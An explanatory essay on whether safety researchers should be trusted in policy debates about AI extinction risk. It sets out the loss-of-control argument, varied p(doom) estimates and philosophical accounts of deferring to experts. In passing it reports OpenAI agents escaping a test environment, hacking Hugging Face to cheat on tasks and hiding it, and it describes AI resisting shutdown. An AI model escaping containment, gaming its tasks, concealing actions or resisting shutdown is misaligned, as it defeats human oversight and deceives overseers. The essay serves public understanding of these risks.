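# Should expert safety researchers be trusted in policy debates about AI extinction risk?

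## What is being asked, and why does it matter now?

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for decades, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced it to general readers in 2014. Since 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies have called the risk serious. So have two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current systems. In 2026, well over a thousand employees of those companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development.

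Almost nobody outside the AI companies can check what safety researchers say. Legislators and voters cannot inspect unreleased models, and few of them could judge the technical arguments. It therefore matters how far they should take the researchers' word.

### The claim

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, divides the feared routes to catastrophe into two kinds. People might use very capable AI to do enormous harm, for instance by making a biological weapon, or they might lose control of the AI itself. The usual argument for loss of control starts from the fact that developers train systems to pursue goals. A system that plans well works out intermediate steps, or subgoals, and for almost any goal it helps to have more resources and to stay switched on. People who can switch the system off are then an obstacle. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to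 modern AI, makes a similar argument. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks a system's own subgoals could give it a reason to remove humans, even with no malicious person involved.

Much of the recent alarm is about how quickly AI could improve. If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, each generation could build the next faster than people can study it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

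The claim concerns future systems. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's AI cannot make humanity lose control. Systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Critics also dispute the final step, from a powerful and hostile machine to the death of everyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, meaning more capable than people at nearly everything. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complains that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how motive and superintelligence together would kill every human.

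People in the field often state their estimates as p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The estimates that Scribner collected vary widely: the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

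### Which experts?

News reports tend to call everyone in this debate an expert, but the word covers at least four groups with different kinds of knowledge.

Safety researchers work mainly on how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They work at companies, universities and independent institutes. Evan Hubinger, for example, leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that thinking about how to stop it was "literally my day job". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his comment and several others from company staff.

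"AI researchers" here means people who publish on AI or build it, whether or not they study safety. Even eminent researchers disagree about AI's risks. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, but LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about those risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Knowing how to make a neural network learn is also different from knowing what a society full of superhuman machines would be like.

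Company leaders see unreleased models and internal plans, and they have a great deal of money at stake. They also disagree. Amodei warns of catastrophe, whereas Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, says there is a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

Professional forecasters rarely appear in headlines about AI risk. The best of them, superforecasters, have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly about political and economic events over short periods. They may know little about neural networks, but they have practice in assigning probabilities to uncertain events and having their accuracy scored.

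### How the question reached the public

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, put the claim before a mass audience on 30 May 2023 with a one-sentence statement. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with philosophers, climate scientists and specialists in pandemics. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement was deliberately short. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The brevity also let people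 sign without committing to a probability, a date or any concrete measure.

A year later, current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of autonomous systems. The 2026 warnings repeated earlier concerns, but more insiders were willing to sign them.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was published on 28 July. Its signatories all work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. They wrote that these companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. The statement does not use the word "extinction". Fortune (2026) reported more than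 1,200 signatories the day after publication, and the count on the statement's page is now 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and, this time, Meta.

Within a week, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory rules. He gave two grounds for concern: recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments, and "serious warnings from the people building them" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

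In the best-known of those incidents, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks independently) broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on their tasks, and they concealed it. Connor Martin, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), considers the hack one of the main causes of the shift in public opinion. LeCun, in the conversation with Forlini, said that the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them and that the containment was "leaky and horribly designed". The two men accept the same facts but disagree about whether better engineering would solve the problem.

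On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. Coxon was an AI researcher, not a safety researcher, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", Coxon wrote, and gave the end of the decade as the date. Tom's Hardware reports in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) that Coxon expected "superhuman systems" that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. The opening post had drawn 169 million views when Osterhout reproduced it a week later in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026).

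Hubinger replied the same night that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, also quote Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing highly capable models and wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. The next day Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", a remark that Ball (2026) records with some dismay in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, Hinton added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that 1 per cent would be a foolish one. That weekend Amodei published an essay in favour of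 deliberately slowing frontier AI development, and within 24 hours leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.

### Three things "trust" can mean

Commentators soon began debating Coxon's standing too. In a reply that Osterhout reproduces, the political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised that anyone could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Marcus considers this sort of dismissal unfair because Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, but doesn't think that experience supports everything Coxon said. Someone with that career can testify to what people at two companies believe, but whether those people are right is partly outside Coxon's expertise.

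Suppose staff at these companies sincerely hold the views that Coxon ascribes to them. Someone who then says "trust the experts" may be asking the public to believe that the risk is real, to accept the experts' estimate of its probability, or to adopt the policy they favor.

Believing that the risk is real means holding that extinction through AI could happen and deserves serious attention. The 2023 signatories asked for little more. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied to Hubinger that he had no probability to offer for literal extinction but saw a number of ways AI could go badly for humanity. Hinton has retreated to a similar position. In September Huang attacked Hinton's published estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026) reports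 Hinton's answer, from an interview with the *Guardian*, that the figure is not a prediction and only conveys that something extremely serious could really happen. Hinton said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. The comparison is a good one, but it depends on the number, because people get into cars every day at some much smaller risk of rolling over.

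Accepting a probability is a larger commitment, and the speakers themselves do little to encourage it. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Reports also differ on what the figures refer to. Scribner's September report attaches Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent to societal collapse, and 凤凰网 attaches it to human extinction over the coming decades, while the exchange on *Newsnight* was about extinction within ten years. Huang's estimate of zero covers only the period to 2030, so he and Hubinger could both be right. The size of the number still matters a great deal to anyone weighing the danger against the cost of preventing it. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in ten thousand to 800,000. Both would justify some effort, but the higher risk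 would justify much more.

Adopting the experts' policy is a further step, because people who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, describe the same threat, but one resigned while the other stayed and vouched for the company's good intentions. The open letters show the same split. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of the main ones, notes that Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell supported the 2023 call for a pause, but that Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. Company leaders were more willing to sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which contained no restrictions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A year later, Hinton and 400 scientists asked for a global body to contain AI, according to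 Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

Agreement on a policy can also conceal disagreement about the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the letter on grounds that Schulman could share and that don't require the reader to have a p(doom). He argues that nobody knows what is coming, and that in many possible futures people will need the ability to slow development, which they cannot improvise at the last moment.

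### Four answers

The question involves two kinds of authority. A person has epistemic authority on a subject if their standing gives others reason to believe what they say about it. Political authority is a right to make decisions that bind other people. The main answers differ over how much of each kind safety researchers have.

One answer is to defer to safety researchers, adopting their judgement in place of one's own. They have spent the most time on the problem, some of them work with models the public has not seen, and a mistake that led to extinction could not be corrected. But it is unclear whom to defer to when one researcher puts the risk at "more than 10 per cent" and another at 99.99 per cent.

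A more cautious course is to count safety researchers' word as evidence and weigh it with everything else. VandeHei and Allen come close to this position, calling the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thinking it reckless not to take them seriously, given what the insiders can see. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much weight the evidence deserves, and legislators may vote quite differently depending on how much they give it.

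Others would discount the warnings. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Ball argues that the AI industry has been free to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists have barely asked where the claims come from because they assume the people who make the technology know best. Anyone who discounts the warnings still has to estimate the risk another way, since people with a stake in the debate can be telling the truth.

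The remaining answer is that the public should decide, whatever the researchers say. The Future of Life Institute included part of this in its proposed ban, which was to last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". People can hold this position whatever they think of the researchers' knowledge, because it is about political authority. A voter could accept Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate and still insist that elected governments, not Hubinger's colleagues, decide what to do about it.

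## When should someone who is not an expert believe one?

People get most of their beliefs from others. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), an article by the philosopher John Hardwig, opens with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. If trusting experts were irrational, nearly everyone would be irrational nearly all the time. It is harder to say when that trust is justified.

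### Why thinking for oneself can be a mistake

According to Hardwig, a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. The layperson's reasons are all about the expert, for instance that she has done the necessary research. Hardwig thinks the belief can be rational even if the layperson may be unable to do that research, judge its quality or even understand it.

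This goes against an old ideal, which Hardwig traces to Kant's maxim to "think for oneself". Someone who followed the maxim on every subject would have cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who relied on specialists. Even scientists don't follow it. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured 300,000 particle events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

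Hardwig concludes that laypeople who recognise someone as an expert may raise objections, but must let the expert judge whether an objection is any good, even if it still seems good to them. He does allow them to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Fellow specialists can ignore such suspicions because they can test the argument itself, but laypeople have little else to judge by. Hardwig admits that when even the best experts disagree, laypeople have no rational way to choose between them and should suspend belief if possible.

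Hardwig writes in a footnote that experts are less likely to be wrong than other people whenever sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. It is easy to accept that this condition holds for cancer drugs. It is much less obvious for human extinction from AI, which has never happened, because long experience improves judgement mainly where people regularly find out whether they were right. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi is sceptical of experts more generally, citing evidence that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. If Mizrahi is right, neither group deserves much confidence on such questions, which doesn't give novices a reason to prefer their own opinions.

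### Two doctors and one knee

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) addresses the case that Hardwig leaves unsolved, in which experts disagree. Goldman objects to Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as "blind". He considers a novice who has no opinions about the subject that are worth relying on, and who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. He asks whether the novice, while remaining a novice, can have good grounds for trusting one of them more.

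Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. A person can have a reputation for expertise without deserving it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice tell who deserves it: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

Suppose a patient has a painful knee and cannot read the scan of it. A surgeon advises an operation, while a sports physician advises six months of exercises and thinks the operation would be useless.

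The patient can begin by listening to both of them argue. Much of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can tell whether it is true, so the patient can't judge the arguments by checking their premises. But if the physician has an answer to every point the surgeon makes, and the surgeon never answers the physician's, the physician probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the patient draws a conclusion about the speakers and only then about the knee. This method is easily abused, because a quick, smooth reply may come from practice at debating rather than hard thought about the objection.

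If someone asks more doctors and nearly all of them agree with the physician, that is normally a good reason to believe the physician too. But an extra opinion is evidence only to the extent that the person giving it would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Five junior surgeons who repeat whatever their head of department thinks add no evidence beyond the head's own opinion.

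Credentials are also a form of agreement. When an examining board certifies a surgeon, established surgeons are vouching that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A patient who already has reason to trust orthopaedic medicine can therefore use certification to rule out an impostor, but will learn little from it about which of two fully qualified doctors is right. The members of a profession can also hold plenty of credentials and still know less than they think. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health professions as an example.

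The patient may then discover that the hospital pays the surgeon for each operation. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to put more trust in an expert with no such interest, if the two are otherwise equal. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well. But a patient who knew only the sponsor would still be right to treat a favourable report from a company with more caution.

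A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder to detect. Goldman mentions researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because they are competing for funds. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the experts may have biases or interests of their own, and suspects this is usually the case. For example, a physician who recommends exercise might run an exercise clinic.

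Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a claim that is beyond them at one time can be obvious at another. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something other people don't. Luck becomes a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines and picks the one that works.

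The patient with the knee injury would want to know how earlier patients with the same injury fared under each doctor. Some knees recover without treatment, so the comparison should include untreated people. Goldman adds that if a doctor has a proven record, it is reasonable to place some trust in the people that doctor trained or recommends.

Goldman offers no formula for combining the five. If the surgeon spoke more fluently and had the grander title, but the physician's patients were walking better a year later, the patient should believe the physician. Fluency and titles matter only as signs that an expert tends to be right, and the record of past patients is much more direct evidence of that. Patients can seldom get such records, though, and Goldman concedes that a juror, for example, has no chance to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

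### Should an expert's belief replace one's own?

A novice who has found someone to trust must still decide what to do with any reasons of their own. Linda Zagzebski has given the most demanding answer. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), which restates and defends the theory of her 2012 book, she holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Similarly, a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry. The driver still has the other reasons but does not use them. Zagzebski thinks I am justified in treating someone as an authority in this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself.

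The main argument for pre-emption comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. If an expert is right more often than I am, then whenever I override her opinion with mine, I return to my own higher rate of error. Zagzebski illustrates the point with experiments in which subjects predict the next flash of a light that is green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green about three-quarters of the time. If the flashes come at random, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

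In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Jennifer Lackey rejects both the theory and the argument. She imagines a trusted pastor who tells a parishioner that women are morally inferior to men. The parishioner has a lifetime of evidence against this, but if the pastor's word has replaced all of it, the parishioner has no basis for recognising that the claim is outrageous. Cult members can also conscientiously judge that they do best by believing their leaders, because the cult has formed the judgement they use. And someone who gives up an authority after years of pre-emption has collected little other evidence to rely on.

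As for the rats, Lackey points out that people would do equally well if they treated the expert's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh their other evidence every time, without setting any of it aside. They would do better still by following the expert except when they knew she was wrong. Lackey therefore thinks of experts as advisers, like expert witnesses in court. Jurors weigh a witness's testimony along with everything else they have heard, and there would be little point in having jurors if they had to adopt the witness's belief. When people know almost nothing about a subject, an adviser's word may settle the matter for them, but it does so because they have evidence that the adviser is reliable.

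An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a competent colleague, who didn't pass on the test results. The diagnosis is true and Matilda may know it, but she can't properly assert it as an expert because she can't explain or defend it. By that standard, an engineer who warns of extinction only because respected colleagues do is not giving expert testimony about the danger.

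In *Preemptive Authority*, Thomas Grundmann tries to rescue pre-emption by arguing that an expert's judgement replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's own field, so people can still reject some absurd claims on other grounds. He also denies that sounding absurd in itself counts against a claim. For example, most people guess that if 12 metres were added to a rope tied tightly round the equator, the rope would barely clear the ground. It would actually stand about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, because the gap is the extra length divided by 2π, whatever the size of the planet.

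Grundmann's example is a useful warning to anyone who dismisses AI extinction because it sounds like science fiction. But he also limits experts' authority to their own field, and the argument for extinction risk depends on more than machine learning. It also has premises about how companies, armies and governments would behave, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

For AI extinction, Lackey's model is the better guide. People can only let an authority's belief replace their own if they know who the authority is, and Hinton and LeCun cannot both be that authority because they disagree. Zagzebski accepts that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete, and comparing those degrees is already a kind of weighing. Pre-emption also helps less when the authority is unsure. Zagzebski notes that an authority may tell people to withhold judgement, and a person who deferred to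 Hinton's remark that figures for the risk are wild guesses would have no figure to adopt.

Lackey's model also has a weakness. She is confident that people can pick out good advisers even when they can't tell who is right, because they can see who explains things clearly and listens well. These qualities matter in a hospital ethics consultant, one of her main examples, but an adviser who has them can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the probability of extinction.

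### Fields where only an expert can recognise an expert

Goldman's best test depends on results that outsiders can see, and some subjects have none. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen sorts fields by how an outsider might check them. In some, anyone can see success, as when a mechanic's customer knows whether the car starts. Aeronautical engineering is far more difficult, but planes rarely crash, so outsiders have good reason to trust the field and therefore the engineers it licenses. Particle physics produces little that an outsider can judge, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors and bombs work.

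C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no visible results and no link to a field that has them. On an island, only someone who already has expertise can recognise it in others. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and the arts. A less extreme case is a "cognitive swamp", where tests exist but are so obscure that outsiders can't use them for a long time. High finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

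Islands are dangerous even for careful and honest people. Someone with slightly mistaken views will tend to choose advisers who share the mistake. Those advisers will strengthen it, making the person's next choice of adviser worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even on an island, though other philosophers have concluded that it is useless there because only novices need it and they can't find it. In his view, people with a moderately reliable sense of the subject can pick good advisers and learn from them, but they can't count on experts to save them if their own sense is badly wrong. A complete novice is in a poor position, and the best course is to check that the subject really is an island, because a neighbouring field may have visible results or some part of the subject may be simple enough to learn. It would also be sensible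 to consult people who start from different assumptions, since advisers chosen for sounding right are most likely to repeat one's own mistakes.

Outsiders seem able to check only part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Anyone can use AI systems and see that they work, which is good evidence that AI researchers know how to build them. Those researchers also take some safety research seriously enough to use it. But a working chatbot does not confirm a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Researchers can test parts of the argument on current models, such as whether the models conceal what they are doing, and outsiders can follow the results. There is no such test for the further claim that AI would kill everyone.

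### Which tests work for AI extinction?

Non-experts can use two of Goldman's tests now. The first is to compare the arguments, which both sides have published. A patient reader can follow the case about subgoals and off-switches without any mathematics, then check whether critics have answered it and whether its defenders have replied. This will probably teach the reader more about which objections survive than about the size of the risk. The second test is to look at the experts' interests, which are fairly easy to discover because most of the prominent speakers have known employers and many have known investments. But this test won't clearly distinguish the two sides, since Amodei and Huang both have a great deal to gain from AI.

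Novices can use agreement among experts as evidence, but with more care. They can easily count signatures, but they also need to know how many signatories reached their view independently and whether those who signed are typical of those who were asked.

Credentials are little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction risk. A doctorate or a Turing Award is evidence that someone understands neural networks, but neither certifies skill at forecasting human extinction. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all hold the Turing Award, yet LeCun disagrees with the other two about the risk.

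Nobody can apply the track-record test to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Bystanders in Santa Fe will be able to see whether the eclipse happens, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check the prediction. If humanity is still here in ten years, that will not refute Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 per cent", just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain. A novice can still check what the same people predicted about nearer events, such as how soon AI systems would acquire a particular ability or start to deceive their developers.

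## Does anyone have expertise on AI extinction?

Spending years studying the danger of AI extinction might make someone an authority on it in a way that winning a Turing Award does not, so safety researchers have the better claim to expertise.

### The case for safety researchers

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who has put his p(doom) at 99.99 per cent, thinks the public listens to the wrong people. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he points out that most AI researchers do not study safety. They specialise in a branch of the field such as computer vision, and mastering one branch does not bring mastery of the others. He compares them to someone who knows everything about cement but not where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that people with cancer listen to oncologists and ignore business executives, yet audiences for debates about AI listen to psychologists and web developers.

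This is a good reason to discount AI researchers who dismiss the danger, or are alarmed by it, without having studied it. But it does not follow that safety researchers have the missing expertise. People who design emergency exits can learn from thousands of real fires, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligent machine escape human control. Yampolskiy partly concedes this, saying that the evidence is weaker for future systems than for existing ones because nobody can test a machine that does not exist.

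In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether AI researchers who doubt the extinction risk know the arguments for it. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 of them (about 10 per cent) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry. Only 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

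Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea about subgoals that the usual argument for loss of control depends on. Yet 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and just 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Fifty-eight per cent had at most heard the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

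Field also asked whether people agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

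These numbers fit just as well with the opposite explanation, that people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, while people who find the idea silly do not. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, for example, while most other philosophers do not, and few people take this as evidence that studying the subject leads to the truth. The link Field found is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion (0.23 squared).

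An experiment in Field's survey bears on which explanation is right. Each participant read one randomly chosen text: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, the arguments about AI should have changed some minds. Opinions hardly moved, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. However, people learn little from reading an excerpt for five minutes, and only 87 participants reached the final third of the survey, too few to reveal a small effect.

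A more thorough attempt had a similar result. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. The two groups remained far apart after extensive exposure to each other's arguments. So Field has good evidence that many AI researchers have not studied the case for extinction risk, but not that studying it would persuade them.

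### The case against deferring to anyone

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that someone can know the whole literature on AI extinction risk and still have no reliable way to estimate how likely extinction is. They say there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: point to similar past events, calculate it from a theory, or ask people to trust one's judgement.

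Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. To estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

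A good theory can make up for missing cases. No civilisation-ending asteroid has struck the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable theory. Some forecasters have tried to use the brain's computing power to estimate how much human-level AI would need, but such an estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

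That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants gave in a large forecasting tournament in 2022. Some participants imagined that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others suggested that it might accidentally wipe people out by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge in these speculations, and they think a good record on ordinary forecasts cannot establish skill at forecasting extinction. They conclude that nobody should defer to the AI safety community, and that governments need a better justification for costly restrictions than these numbers.

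This is a strong case against treating 10 per cent as a measurement, but it applies equally to 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That is a forecast about an unprecedented event too, so by their own standard it needs a reference class or a theory. Their argument still leaves room for the more modest claim that the risk is real, because a person can have good reasons for concern without being able to calculate a probability.

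### When is a hunch worth something?

Some people make excellent judgements that they can't explain. An experienced nurse may sense that a baby is gravely ill before any test confirms it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied skilled decisions by firefighters and others. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuitions like the nurse's. The environment must be regular enough for reliable warning signs to exist, and people must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

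Nursing and firefighting meet these conditions fairly well, but picking individual shares and forecasting politics decades ahead do not, however clever the forecaster. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is reliable, because people feel sure when their evidence forms a consistent story, even if they have little of it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who kept correctly predicting which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

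A professional may be skilled at one task and have no skill at a closely related one. A safety researcher who tests AI models can see within days whether a new scenario makes them lie, and over time may become good at guessing which scenarios will. This kind of practice builds skill, although a researcher who keeps adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves may learn the wrong lesson from success. But no safety researcher has had any practice at predicting whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone.

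The critics have no better claim to expertise. Yann LeCun has had decades of feedback on how to make neural networks learn, but none on how to control a machine more intelligent than himself. Superforecasters receive regular scores, but mostly on questions about the near future. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, whereas an explicit argument can be sound whoever makes it, so critics still have to answer the argument about subgoals. But when a researcher goes from that argument to "more than 10 per cent", the number comes almost entirely from intuition.

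### Trespassing

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one of them for chemistry, and later told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it did not work. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes Pauling as a trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the evidence or skills to do so reliably. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common where a question belongs to several fields. To explain what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

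Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a question of this kind. A computer scientist who predicts that governments will react too late is trespassing, and so is one who predicts that companies will fix any serious danger before releasing a product. Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. The first two hardly apply to AI extinction, since political history is relevant and nobody's evidence is conclusive.

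Skills sometimes carry over to new problems. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, because the same principle still applied. It is less clear which principle of machine learning would help someone predict how a parliament will behave.

The economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise in his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. Safety researchers largely drew the boundaries of their own field, so they cannot exclude critics simply by calling them outsiders. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders have a good defence for weighing in more often than most philosophers recognise, but only if they know whose opinions to take very seriously. An AI researcher who has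 never heard of instrumental convergence would fail that test, as would a safety researcher who predicts an arms race without consulting anyone who has studied one.

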